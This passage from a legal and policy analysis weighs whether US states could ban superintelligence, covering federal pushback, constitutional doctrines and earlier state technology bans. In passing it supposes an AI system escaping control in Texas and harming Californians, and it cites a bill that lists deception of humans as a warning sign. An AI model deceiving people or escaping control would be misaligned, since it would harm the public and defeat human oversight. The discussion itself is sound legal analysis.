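The Justice Department therefore got most of what it wanted without a ruling, but the officials it was pressing already wanted to back down. A governor and attorney general who believed in their law could have refused the deal and made a judge decide. The department's equal protection claim would be useless against a ban on superintelligence, which doesn't treat people differently by race or sex. xAI's claim that the law regulates activity in other states could still be made against such a ban.

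The suit continued, at least for a time, after Colorado repealed the old act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the suit could still delay the new law. McDermott expected xAI and the department to challenge the replacement, while EPIC thought the rewrite might make some or all of the claims moot.

### Has the pressure deterred states?

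The table lists what happened to the best-known state measures after Trump signed the order.

| State | Who controls it | Measure | Pressure beyond the order itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Democrats | RAISE Act | None known | Governor signed it eight days after the order, in return for a weaker replacement |
| Utah | Republicans | HB 286, a frontier transparency bill | White House letter to the Senate majority leader | Died in the Senate |
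| Florida | Republicans | Bill on children, chatbots and other AI issues | House speaker cited Trump's position | House refused to advance it |
| Colorado | Democrats | 2024 AI Act | Named in the order; Justice Department joined a suit | Legislature replaced it with a narrower law |
| Illinois | Democrats | SB 315 | None known | Governor signed the strictest of the three frontier laws |
| California | Democrats | SB 813 and AB 1405 on AI auditors | None known | Governor signed both |

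The pressure worked where Republicans ran the legislature but had little visible effect on Democrats, except in Colorado, where the governor agreed with much of the criticism. Illinois Republicans voted for SB 315 almost unanimously, but Democrats could have passed it without them. Some of the pressure's effect can't be seen, because a legislator who fears losing a grant may never file a bill.

There isn't much evidence that the order provoked states into acting either. New York's bill was already with the governor when Trump signed the order, and Governors Newsom and Hochul took up kill switches only after the July attack. The order did give Democrats in Congress something to oppose. Six days after it, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act, which would deny federal funds for carrying out the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches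 Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). He also proposed it as an amendment to a spending bill. Democrats could try that again in 2027 with control of both chambers, and Trump would find a spending bill harder to veto than a standalone bill.

State attorneys general can act against AI developers under general consumer protection laws, which the order barely affects. In October, eight of them sued OpenAI under laws against unfair and deceptive practices, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, saw the coordinated suits as a sign of a new willingness to move quickly against AI developers. Trump directed the task force at state AI laws, so general consumer protection statutes are difficult for it to target. The FTC's theory that misleading claims about AI are deceptive also helps the states, because their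 suits rely on much the same idea.

### What the president could do about a ban

If a state banned superintelligence, the Justice Department would probably sue before the law took effect, either alone or alongside a company, as it did in Colorado. It would ask for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law until the court decides the case. The judge would consider which side was likely to win and which would suffer more from waiting.

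Suspending an ordinary law for a year or two does limited damage, but an early ruling on whether to suspend a ban on superintelligence could decide whether a company builds it. A company protected by an injunction might finish training the system before the appeals ended. If the judge refused the injunction, executives would risk prosecution by starting work, and few would do so. Even with an injunction, a cautious company might hold back, because the Supreme Court has never settled whether a state can punish what someone did under an injunction that a higher court later overturned.

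Trump could not void the ban simply by calling AI a matter of national security. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, because no law authorized it. Presidents have had more success against states in foreign affairs. In 2003 the Court voted 5–4 to block a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust, because it interfered with agreements the president had made with Germany and other countries. If Trump signed an agreement with foreign governments to develop advanced AI together, he could argue that a state ban obstructed it. An agreement to limit superintelligence would help the state instead.

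The president could also use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets him require companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense and protects them from liability for what they do to comply. Trump could order a developer to build a system for the military, and the developer could claim that protection if the state tried to punish it, though courts might not accept the claim. In April 2020 Trump used the act to keep meat plants open while local health officials were closing some of them. When workers' families sued Tyson Foods over deaths from COVID-19, the company argued that it had been acting under federal direction, and two federal appeals courts rejected the argument. The act's main powers also expire unless Congress renews them, which gives the new Democratic majorities some say over their use.

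Trump might avoid the fight over the ban by having the federal government build the system. The Energy Department already runs some of the world's largest supercomputers at its national laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore in California. A state has very little power over federal work on federal property, and none of the three designs for a state ban would stop such a project.

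## Would a state ban survive in court?

No state has banned superintelligence, so no judge has ruled on such a ban. The closest precedents concern nuclear reactors, pork and encryption software. Going by those, a state could probably defend a research ban or a supply ban if it drafted the law carefully, but courts would probably strike down much of a business-wide ban.

A developer or the Justice Department could claim that the ban conflicts with federal law, burdens trade between states, restricts speech, intrudes on foreign and military affairs, or defines the crime too vaguely. A developer might also claim that the state had taken its property without paying for it.

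### Preemption and the nuclear cases

Congress has not expressly overridden state laws on AI safety, but a court can still strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal statute or obstructs the statute's purpose. A court can also strike one down if federal regulation covers the subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room to regulate, which lawyers call field preemption.

Both sides would start with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development* (1983). In 1976 California stopped certifying new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. No such method existed. Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 reserved nuclear safety to the federal government.

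The Court took the case although neither utility had an application pending. A plant took 12 to 14 years to plan, and the companies would have had to spend millions of dollars without knowing whether the halt was valid. A developer planning a billion-dollar training run could make the same argument, so it probably wouldn't have to break a ban to challenge it.

Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, found that Congress had divided authority over nuclear power. The federal government controlled radiation safety, while the states kept their old power to decide whether a power plant was needed and worth the cost. A state halt based on safety would therefore have been void, because it would have regulated a field that Congress had reserved for the federal government and contradicted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decision that construction could continue while the waste problem remained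 unsolved.

The case then depended on why California had acted. The state argued that its reasons were economic, because without permanent disposal, storage pools would fill up and reactors might have to close, which made nuclear power an unpredictable investment. The utilities had some evidence of another motive, since legislators had passed the halt as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot initiative that cited the threat of harm to Californians. White declined to look for a hidden purpose, reasoning that legislators vote for the same law for different reasons and that California could have blocked each plant on economic grounds anyway.

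The utilities also argued that the halt frustrated Congress's aim of developing nuclear power. White replied that Congress had not wanted nuclear power "at all costs", and that a federal license allows a company to build a plant but doesn't require it to. All nine justices ruled for California, though Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens would have let a state refuse new plants even for safety reasons. Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear* approved of the result but criticized the Court for giving little useful guidance on preemption.

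A state that banned superintelligence could not use California's argument, because the ban's purpose would be safety and its sponsors would have said so in hearings. If Congress had put AI safety under a federal regulator, as it did with reactor safety, White's reasoning would probably defeat all three designs. But no federal agency licenses frontier models, so a state ban would not enter a field reserved to the federal government or contradict a federal finding that superintelligence is safe enough to build.

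A developer could still argue that a California ban obstructs the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which aims in part to maintain American leadership in AI research. But the act mainly coordinates and funds research, and White's remark about "all costs" also counters this argument. The president's preference for light regulation adds little to the developer's case, because a state law isn't invalid merely because it departs from federal policy, as Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* explains.

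The next nuclear case went further in the states' favor. In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), six U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld Virginia's ban on all uranium mining. A company wanted to mine Coles Hill, said to be the country's largest known deposit, with an estimated 119 million pounds of ore, according to Route Fifty's *State's Ban on Uranium Mining Upheld by U.S. Supreme Court* (2019). The company argued that Virginia's real concern was processing the ore and storing the waste, which federal regulators control. But the Atomic Energy Act gives those regulators power over uranium only after someone has removed it from the ground, so mining remained a state matter whatever Virginia's motive.

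Three of those six, in an opinion by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wanted judges to look at what a state law does and to find Congress's purposes only in the text of its statutes. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others agreed with the result but thought Gorsuch had gone further than the case required. Rassenfoss (2021), in *Unstable Elements*, saw the split as evidence of a wider division over whether obstructing a federal purpose should be enough to defeat a state law, a test critics consider vague. That division should help a state defending a ban, since the federal government would probably rely on that test. But Chief Justice John Roberts and two others dissented, arguing that a state should not ban an activity it controls as an indirect way of regulating one it doesn't.

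Much like Virginia's mining ban, a research ban stops an activity that federal law does not regulate, and it applies before the stages that federal agencies do regulate, such as marketing to consumers and exporting technology. It would be protected from preemption only while federal law left research unregulated. If Congress created a licensing system for frontier models, developers would cite White's opinion against every state ban, and the states would need a clause in the federal statute that preserved their laws.

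### Trade between states

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long inferred that it also limits what states can do where Congress has not legislated. Under this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts almost always strike down state laws that favor local businesses over outsiders. Under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they can also strike down a law that treats both alike if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. Some lawyers argue that there is another limit on state laws that in practice control trade outside the state.

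That last argument reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which forbids selling pork in the state if it comes from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. Producers estimated that compliance would raise farm production costs by 9.2%. They conceded that the law treated in-state and out-of-state farmers alike, but argued that it controlled farming in other states and that its costs outweighed its benefits.

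California won. Gorsuch, writing for the Court, found no general rule against state laws that affect conduct in other states. He noted that income taxes, libel laws and environmental rules all have such effects. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, a Texas Law Review article, describes the Court as unanimous on this point.

The justices disagreed about whether judges could weigh the law's costs against its benefits. Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought no judge could compare farmers' expenses with voters' moral and health concerns. Four justices, including Gorsuch and Thomas, thought the producers hadn't shown a substantial burden on interstate trade. The other four justices would have let the suit continue. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant*, a law firm's summary, records Roberts's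 observation that a majority still accepted that judges could weigh the burdens of a law that doesn't discriminate. So a developer could still ask a court to weigh the burdens of an AI ban.

A research ban is the easiest design to defend against a claim of protectionism, because its burden falls on companies working in the state that passed it. A California ban, for example, would outlaw the most ambitious project of the state's own AI industry, so nobody could plausibly accuse the state of protecting that industry.

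A supply ban resembles Proposition 12, because it controls only what companies sell in the state. The Supreme Court accepted as early as 1880 that a state may exclude goods it considers harmful, as long as it doesn't discriminate. It wouldn't matter much that an Illinois ban would fall entirely on outsiders because the state has no leading AI company. In 1978, Exxon lost its challenge to a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running gas stations, although every producer affected was based elsewhere. But a ban that copied the RAISE Act's exemption for research at New York's own colleges would give challengers evidence of favoritism.

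The weighing test is a greater risk for a supply ban. A developer would point to billions of dollars in lost sales and argue that the ban gained Californians very little, since the same system could run in a Nevada data center and still endanger them. The state could cite *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), in which the Court let Maine ban imported baitfish because of poorly understood risks to its wild fish, including parasites, even though the law openly discriminated. A court might also accept uncertainty about the risks of superintelligence as a reason for a ban. But a supply ban, unlike Maine's import ban, can't keep out a danger that starts in another state.

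Kevin Frazier, the University of Texas specialist who favored outside testers over a ban, thinks the pork ruling shouldn't decide AI cases. He argued in the Yale Journal on Regulation that farmers can afford to build new pig pens for California, but AI companies can't afford a separate training run for each state. A run can cost a billion dollars and last for months. Any change a company makes to satisfy one state therefore affects the model that everyone else gets. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* makes a similar argument about New York and Colorado measures that would probably lead companies to change how they train.

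This argument is strong against state safety standards that change how a company trains its models. It is much weaker against a supply ban, because a company can comply by withholding the system from one state and offering an older model there. Companies now routinely identify a user's location and adjust what they offer there. Harvard Law Review's essay traces how this became practical. In 1997 a federal judge struck down a New York law on online adult content partly because publishers couldn't tell where their readers were. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornography sites, a ruling the essay credits with recognizing how far the internet has changed since the 1990s.

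Developers would also cite older cases that struck down state rules on truck mudflaps and train lengths because vehicles that cross many states can't change equipment at each border. Gorsuch rejected that comparison in the pork case, writing, "Pigs are not trucks or trains." An AI model serving the whole country from one data center seems a little more like a train than pork does, but it can reach a customer in Ohio without passing through California.

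### Can a state forbid work done elsewhere?

A business-wide ban would forbid a company that sells chatbots in California from training superintelligence in Texas. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) doesn't protect that kind of law, since the California law it upheld, Proposition 12, applied only to meat that companies chose to sell in the state. Justice Gorsuch's opinion distinguished Proposition 12 from the law in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), where four justices would not enforce an Illinois securities law that directly regulated deals made wholly outside Illinois by people with no connection to the state.

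The state would answer that its ban covers only companies that choose to do business there, so they do have a connection to the state. It would add that a system escaping control in Texas could harm Californians within minutes. This is a serious argument, and criminal law gives it some support. In *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), the Court accepted that a state can punish acts committed elsewhere if the offender intended them to cause harm in the state and they did. But an AI developer doesn't intend to harm Californians, and nobody has been hurt at the time of the training run. Criminal penalties for training in another state would therefore be very hard to defend.

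Civil penalties would face trouble too. In a legal memo on state AI laws, the industry group American Innovators Network (2025) treats this as an open question. It argues that laws directly regulating conduct in other states may be invalid, under either the dormant Commerce Clause or the Constitution's general division of power among the states. It also describes a 2025 federal appeals court ruling against a Minnesota law that tried to control generic drug prices in wholly out-of-state transactions. The court held that challengers didn't have to prove discrimination.

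Courts disagree about how far this principle extends. A critic of state AI laws, writing for the Civitas Institute, conceded that a few federal appeals courts apply it only to laws that control or affirm prices. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in California, applied it more widely in 2018. It sided with a company that California had tried to penalize for burning medical waste in other states, where the method was legal. That ruling predates the pork case, so California could ask the court to reconsider it.

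A business-wide ban might survive in part. The industry memo argues that such laws may be unconstitutional "as applied out-of-state", so a judge could block the ban on work in Texas and leave the ban on work in California intact. The state would then keep a research ban, unless it had written the in-state and out-of-state bans so closely together that a court couldn't separate them.

California could more safely put pressure on work done elsewhere by refusing to buy AI services from any company developing superintelligence. The dormant Commerce Clause doesn't restrict a state when it acts as a customer, although courts have objected when states used purchasing to punish conduct that federal law already regulates. The FRONTIER Act would also preserve state procurement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But a company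 might give up a state contract much more readily than access to California's 39 million customers.

### Is training a model speech?

How strictly a judge reviews a ban under the First Amendment depends on what the ban restricts. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state must prove that it had a compelling reason and chose the least restrictive means, and few such laws survive. If a law restricts expression for reasons unrelated to its message, the state needs an important reason and must avoid restricting much more speech than necessary. A law that restricts only ordinary conduct needs just a rational basis.

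Three appeals court panels have found that software can count as speech. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to post encryption source code online without a government license. That opinion isn't binding because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also found source code protected, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code could be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did when someone ran it.

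Of the three, *Corley* fits a frontier model best. A model's weights are numbers that no one can read for ideas, and the state's concern is what happens when a computer runs them. A judge would therefore probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The state would have to show that weaker measures, such as testing and audits, would not be enough. It could make the main argument for a ban, that a failed test may come too late once a superintelligent system exists.

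Developers would reply that training is a step in making speech, and that a state can't outlaw the process while claiming to leave the product alone. They have a good precedent from the Ninth Circuit, which struck down Hermosa Beach's ban on tattoo parlors in 2010, ruling that tattooing is as expressive as the finished tattoo and that health rules could deal with the risks. A judge would have to decide whether training a model is closer to tattooing or to building a machine. Unlike a tattooist, who chooses each image, a developer doesn't choose what a model will write, which probably favors the state.

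Recent rulings don't settle whether a state ban would survive. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined at an early stage of a wrongful death suit to treat a chatbot's output as speech. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and found that the law satisfied intermediate scrutiny. A state could cite the TikTok ruling to argue that even an outright ban on a platform used by millions can survive. But the justices deferred to Congress on national security, and a state legislature would not get that deference.

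A research ban has to be narrow to survive a free-speech challenge. A ban on "research on superintelligence" would cover papers, lectures and university courses, and a judge would almost certainly block it. The offense should be running the computation that trains the system. A supply ban raises a different problem, because releasing a model is closer to publishing than training one is, especially if the developer posts the weights for anyone to study. Users could also claim a right to receive what the system produces.

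How a state defines superintelligence also matters in court. The Sanders–Casar bill lists the ability to deceive humans among its warning signs. If a state banned a model because of how well it persuades or misleads people, a developer could argue that the law targets the content of the model's writing. A definition based on tasks such as automating AI research would avoid most of that problem.

### The xAI case and the rules a ban would need

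The most advanced speech case on a state AI law concerns disclosure. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) says the summary must cover at least twelve topics. xAI sued on December 29, 2025. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that xAI claims the law forces it to speak, destroys the value of trade secrets, and is unconstitutionally vague.

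On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data law because the company hadn't shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). Loring (2026) cautions that Bernal did not declare the law constitutional. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit judges seemed skeptical of its case at a hearing on November 18 (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). It is unclear when they will rule.

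The judges have to choose a standard of review. xAI wants the strictest, Bernal used the middle one, and California wants the most lenient. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supports relaxed review for laws that help the public get accurate information about commercial products. Transformer reports that a broad win for xAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

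That would hurt a ban indirectly, because the state would lose the company reports it needs to enforce one. A middle outcome is also possible. In another November ruling, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A developer would probably compare its assessments of catastrophic risk to the reports on financial risk, while a state would compare a count of computing operations to measured emissions.

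### Foreign affairs and federal contracts

The federal government could argue that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that a single state has no right to decide it. Its main precedent is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Holocaust insurance case. The majority gave weight to the president's agreements with foreign governments and to California's weak interest in the subject. Justice David Souter suggested that a state acting within its traditional responsibilities would be in a stronger position, and protecting residents from dangerous products is one of the oldest of those responsibilities.

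The Court has since read *Garamendi* narrowly. In 2008 it ruled that President George W. Bush could not order Texas courts to obey an international tribunal, and it described the earlier cases as concerning agreements to settle civil claims with foreign governments or foreigners. A presidential speech about winning an AI race would carry much less legal weight than a signed agreement.

The Ninth Circuit has been more willing to find that a state has intruded on foreign policy. In 2012 it struck down a California law that let heirs of Armenian genocide victims sue insurers. No specific agreement conflicted with the law, but the court thought the state was making a statement about foreign policy. Legislators drafting a ban should therefore leave China out of the bill's findings and explain the danger that superintelligence poses to the state's own residents.

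Federal contracts are a more practical problem. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. States can usually apply general laws to federal contractors, but they can't single contractors out or use a general law to take control of a federal operation. California banned private detention centers in 2019, but the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2022 that the ban probably couldn't apply to a company holding immigrants for the federal government, because it would let the state override a federal decision. The Third Circuit reached a similar result in a New Jersey case in July 2025.

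If the Pentagon hired a company to build a superintelligent system, a judge would probably bar the state from using a research ban or a business-wide ban to stop that project, but could leave the ban in force for the company's commercial work. A supply ban would have the least trouble in court, as long as it didn't cover sales to federal agencies.

An exemption for federal work would avoid the lawsuit but create a large loophole, since a company could develop a system under a small military contract and then use what it learned commercially. The state could limit the exemption to systems that a federal agency specifically ordered and that the company uses for nothing else. Federal lawyers might challenge even that condition if the agency wanted the company to reuse the technology.

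### Vague crimes and lost property

A criminal law is void if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets prosecutors decide that case by case. In a superintelligence ban, phrases such as "most domains" are an obvious target for this kind of challenge. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was, instead of looking at what the defendant had done.

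That ruling would weaken a research ban or a business-wide ban more than a supply ban, because a jury would have to guess what an unfinished model would have become.

The state has some useful replies to the objection that a ban is too vague. Courts tolerate more uncertainty in rules for businesses, which can hire lawyers and ask regulators for advice, than in rules for individuals. They are also more lenient when the prosecutor must prove that the defendant knew what it was doing. A state could make it a crime to train a model for the purpose of creating superintelligence. Companies that have announced this goal would find it hard to deny, but they could easily stop stating it publicly.

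A better solution would be for a state agency to publish a list of tests, human scores for comparison, and the share of tests a system must pass to count as superintelligent. A developer near the threshold could ask the agency for a ruling before continuing. Legislators would have to accept that companies might train models to stay just below the required scores, and that a fixed list would need regular updating. They could also reserve prison sentences for companies that ignore a written order to stop, because a company that has received one can't claim it didn't know.

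Claims for lost property look weaker. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation for property the government takes, but in 1887 the Supreme Court refused to compensate a brewer whose business Kansas had ruined by banning alcohol. In 1992 it said that owners of commercial goods should expect that new regulations could make them worthless. A company stopped from building superintelligence would still own its chips and existing models, and could earn money from both.

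A takings claim would be much stronger if the state confiscated model weights or made a company publish them. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, and xAI relies on that idea in its suit against California's disclosure law. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that the suit is worth following because it previews constitutional arguments, even though the statute is modest. A state can avoid most of the risk by banning only future work and keeping confidential anything its inspectors see.

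### How the three designs compare

No design is strongest on every ground, as the table shows.

| Ground of attack | Research ban | Supply ban | Business-wide ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with current federal law | Probably safe | Probably safe | Probably safe |
| Burden on trade between states | Strongest of the three | Good, but a court may find that it protects residents too little | Weak for work done elsewhere |
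| Free speech | Strongest, if limited to training | Harder, because release resembles publishing | Similar to a research ban |
| Foreign affairs and federal contracts | Probably can't stop work the federal government orders | Strongest, if it exempts federal buyers | Probably can't stop work the federal government orders |
| Vagueness | Hard, because the system is unfinished | Strongest | Hard, for the same reason |
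| Taking of property | Probably safe for future work | Probably safe | Probably safe for future work |

Lawyers disagree most about whether frontier AI is so national that ordinary rules about state power shouldn't apply to it. Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz think it is. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), they argue that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses, and that congressional inaction doesn't entitle states to fill the gap with sweeping laws. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* adds that AI affects interstate trade and speech much more than the farm and factory technologies that states used to regulate. Under that view, a state could punish someone who used a model to commit fraud, but it could not decide which models may be developed.

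Frazier (2026) has gone furthest in developing this view into a legal doctrine. In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, published by the Cato Institute, he argues that the Constitution leaves certain questions too important for individual states to settle, and that more than a century of Supreme Court decisions rest on this principle without naming it. He would use it against state laws that obstruct a national approach to AI. He acknowledges that he is combining existing theories and invites debate over whether he chose the right ones. If courts adopted the doctrine, all three designs would be at risk, including the research ban, which easily survives under present law. But his need to propose it suggests that existing doctrine offers no sure way to defeat them.

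The Harvard essay, by contrast, describes differing state rules as a normal feature of the federal system and argues that challengers should have to prove that a particular law is unworkable or too costly. That is closer to how the justices reasoned in the pork case. But the essay defends state AI laws partly by arguing that they don't regulate conduct wholly outside the state, so it offers little support for a business-wide ban.

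Lawyers who agree on the doctrine may still disagree about how judges will view the danger. A judge who doubts that superintelligence is possible will see a large burden on companies and almost no benefit, while one who takes the warnings seriously will see an ordinary use of the police power to prevent a disaster. To persuade a skeptical judge, the state would need expert witnesses and a careful legislative record. It should prepare both before the bill passes, because the first hearing could come within weeks of the governor's signature.

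## What happened when states banned other technologies first?

States and cities have several times banned a technology before Congress did. Five varied examples are the bans on recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts (1976), human cloning in California (1997), gain-of-function research in Florida (2023), geoengineering in Tennessee (2024) and cultivated meat in Florida (2024). This sample is small and includes only bans that passed, so it is better evidence of what follows a first ban than of how often one passes.

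### Cambridge stops its own laboratories

Recombinant DNA research joins genes from different organisms. In June 1976 a weekly newspaper revealed that Harvard planned a special laboratory for it. Cambridge's mayor, Al Vellucci, learned of the plan from the article and hoped for a two-year halt, according to *From Controversy to Cure*. On July 7 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an activist account from the time, reported that the halt covered only experiments needing the two highest of the four federal containment levels, so Harvard and MIT could continue with the rest.

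The Cambridge City Council later extended its moratorium on recombinant DNA research by three months while a board of nine residents studied the risks (*Testing 'God's Law'*, The Harvard Crimson). Most of the board's members were not scientists. They recommended letting the work go ahead under local rules, and the council agreed in February 1977 (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The council's ordinance required each institution to put its safety procedures in a manual. The city now forbids work at the highest containment level, which Harvard's planned laboratory did not need.

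In 1980 the council recalled the board to study commercial manufacturing, according to McKibben (1980), in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, and in April 1981 it extended its rules to companies. The Harvard Crimson quoted Councilor Sandra Graham as saying "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves." Boston considered binding rules for its university laboratories that summer. Congress debated federal controls in 1977 and 1978 but passed none.

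Biotechnology companies came to Cambridge anyway. The local newspaper Cambridge Day credits the 1976 debate with leading to the boom in Kendall Square, the neighborhood next to MIT. Clear rules probably helped, because companies knew in advance what the city would allow. But the scientists at Harvard and MIT were a stronger attraction, and some of them founded the companies. It is safer to conclude only that a halt of about seven months, followed by firm rules, did not drive the industry away.

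Cambridge is the closest match to California because the people doing the most advanced work were already there. But the council's halt was closer to a pause than a ban, and university biologists had little reason to leave over a few months' delay. An AI company would have more reason to leave because it would lose customers and investors as well as time.

### California bans cloning people but not cloning research

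In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported in March that California state senator Johnston was proposing a moratorium on human cloning because he feared technology might "outstrip" the state's ability to make policy. The biotechnology industry's trade group called his bill premature, although it supported President Clinton's 90-day moratorium. California enacted a five-year moratorium that year. As of February 1998 no other US jurisdiction had done so, according to *Human Cloning*, an article in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal.

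Other states followed, but they disagreed about what to ban. In a 2002 article, Sonfield counted five states with cloning bans. California, Louisiana and Rhode Island banned only cloning to produce a child, while Virginia and Michigan also banned creating cloned embryos for research. Arkansas and Iowa later banned both. Michigan's penalties include $10 million in civil fines and up to ten years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Laws on Human Cloning*.

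California's moratorium was due to expire at the end of 2002. After researchers in Massachusetts announced that they had cloned human embryos, Senator Dede Alpert proposed a permanent ban on reproductive cloning that would still allow embryonic stem cell research, as California Healthline's *Lawmakers Offer Bills to Ban Reproductive Cloning, Permit Embryonic Stem Cell Research* reported. California made the ban permanent. The state's constitution protects research cloning, and a state agency funds it, according to The New Atlantis' *Appendix*.

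Congress never passed a general ban on human cloning, even though hardly anyone defended cloning babies. The House voted in July 2001 to outlaw all human cloning, but the Senate did not agree. In January 2002 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended banning reproductive cloning but permitting cloning to produce stem cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Members who wanted to ban both kinds could not agree on a bill with members who wanted to ban only reproductive cloning. Nearly thirty years after California acted, the only general prohibitions in the US are still state laws. If a state bans superintelligence while Congress argues over definitions, state law could likewise be the only prohibition for a long time.

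California could ban human cloning without hurting its biotechnology companies because section 24185 of its Health and Safety Code prohibits the cell transfer only when the aim is to start a pregnancy that could lead to a birth. Scientists can still perform the same transfer in a dish. AI developers have no equally clear line to stop at, because a training run that produces a better programming assistant and one that produces superintelligence may differ only in scale. Several AI companies also want to build superintelligence, whereas no major biotechnology company planned to sell cloned children.

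### Pathogens and the weather

Gain-of-function research, as the term is used here, makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful in order to study it. Suspicion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory made this research a political issue. Florida banned it in May 2023, while the federal Department of Health and Human Services was still reviewing its own rules (Field 2023). The federal government had withheld funding for some of this work from 2014 to 2017, and President Trump ordered another funding halt in May 2025. Neither halt outlawed privately funded research.

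Florida's ban on enhanced potential pandemic pathogen research had little to stop in the state. In August 2023 Biosafety Now (2023), a group that campaigns for such bans, named the University of Wisconsin, the University of North Carolina, the University of Texas and St. Jude in Tennessee as the important sites for this research, none of them in Florida. Florida Statutes' *Enhanced potential pandemic pathogen research prohibited* also exempts research funded or conducted before the law took effect. A superintelligence ban with the same exemption would let companies that had already started continue their work.

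Wisconsin's 2023 bill, *AB413*, would have cut off a year of state funding to any college that broke the ban. The University of Wisconsin–Madison, whose own researchers the ban would have covered, called the proposal premature, and Governor Tony Evers, a Democrat, showed no interest, according to Wisconsin Watch (2023). Party politics may explain Evers's lack of interest as well as the university's influence does, because Republicans were behind the bill. But Texas and Tennessee had Republican governors and legislatures, and neither had enacted a ban by then. It is unclear how many states have enacted one since.

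States that banned geoengineering had even less activity to stop. The main geoengineering proposal is to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles released high in the atmosphere. In April 2024 Tennessee banned releasing substances into the air "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight", according to SRM360 (2025), a site that follows the subject. Supporters cited a White House report as evidence that someone was planning to control the climate, but State Affairs' *Clear skies ahead?* pointed out that the report found no plans for a comprehensive research program. Some supporters also believed that aircraft were spraying chemicals for mind control.

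Florida and Louisiana passed their own bans in 2025. The University of Houston Law Center (2026) counted 133 bills against geoengineering, weather modification or both in 38 states since 2023, but only three of those states had enacted an outright ban. This is the best available measure of how often such proposals succeed. Most of the bills failed even though there was almost no local industry to oppose them, so a ban on a technology with a local industry would probably be harder to pass.

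In 2024 the city of Alameda, California, stopped a geoengineering experiment without a ban. As the landlord, it refused to let University of Washington researchers continue spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier on city property. California has a little of this kind of leverage over AI companies through state contracts, but it doesn't own their laboratories.

### Cultivated meat and the courts

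Cultivated meat is grown from animal cells without slaughtering an animal. Federal regulators first allowed its sale in June 2023, when they approved chicken from two California startups, according to Fortune (2024). Florida banned making or selling it in May 2024, and Alabama followed the same month. Florida's agriculture commissioner, Wilton Simpson, who owns a farm, presented the ban as protection for farmers, according to WLRN's *Appeals court upholds Florida's ban on lab-grown meat* (2026).

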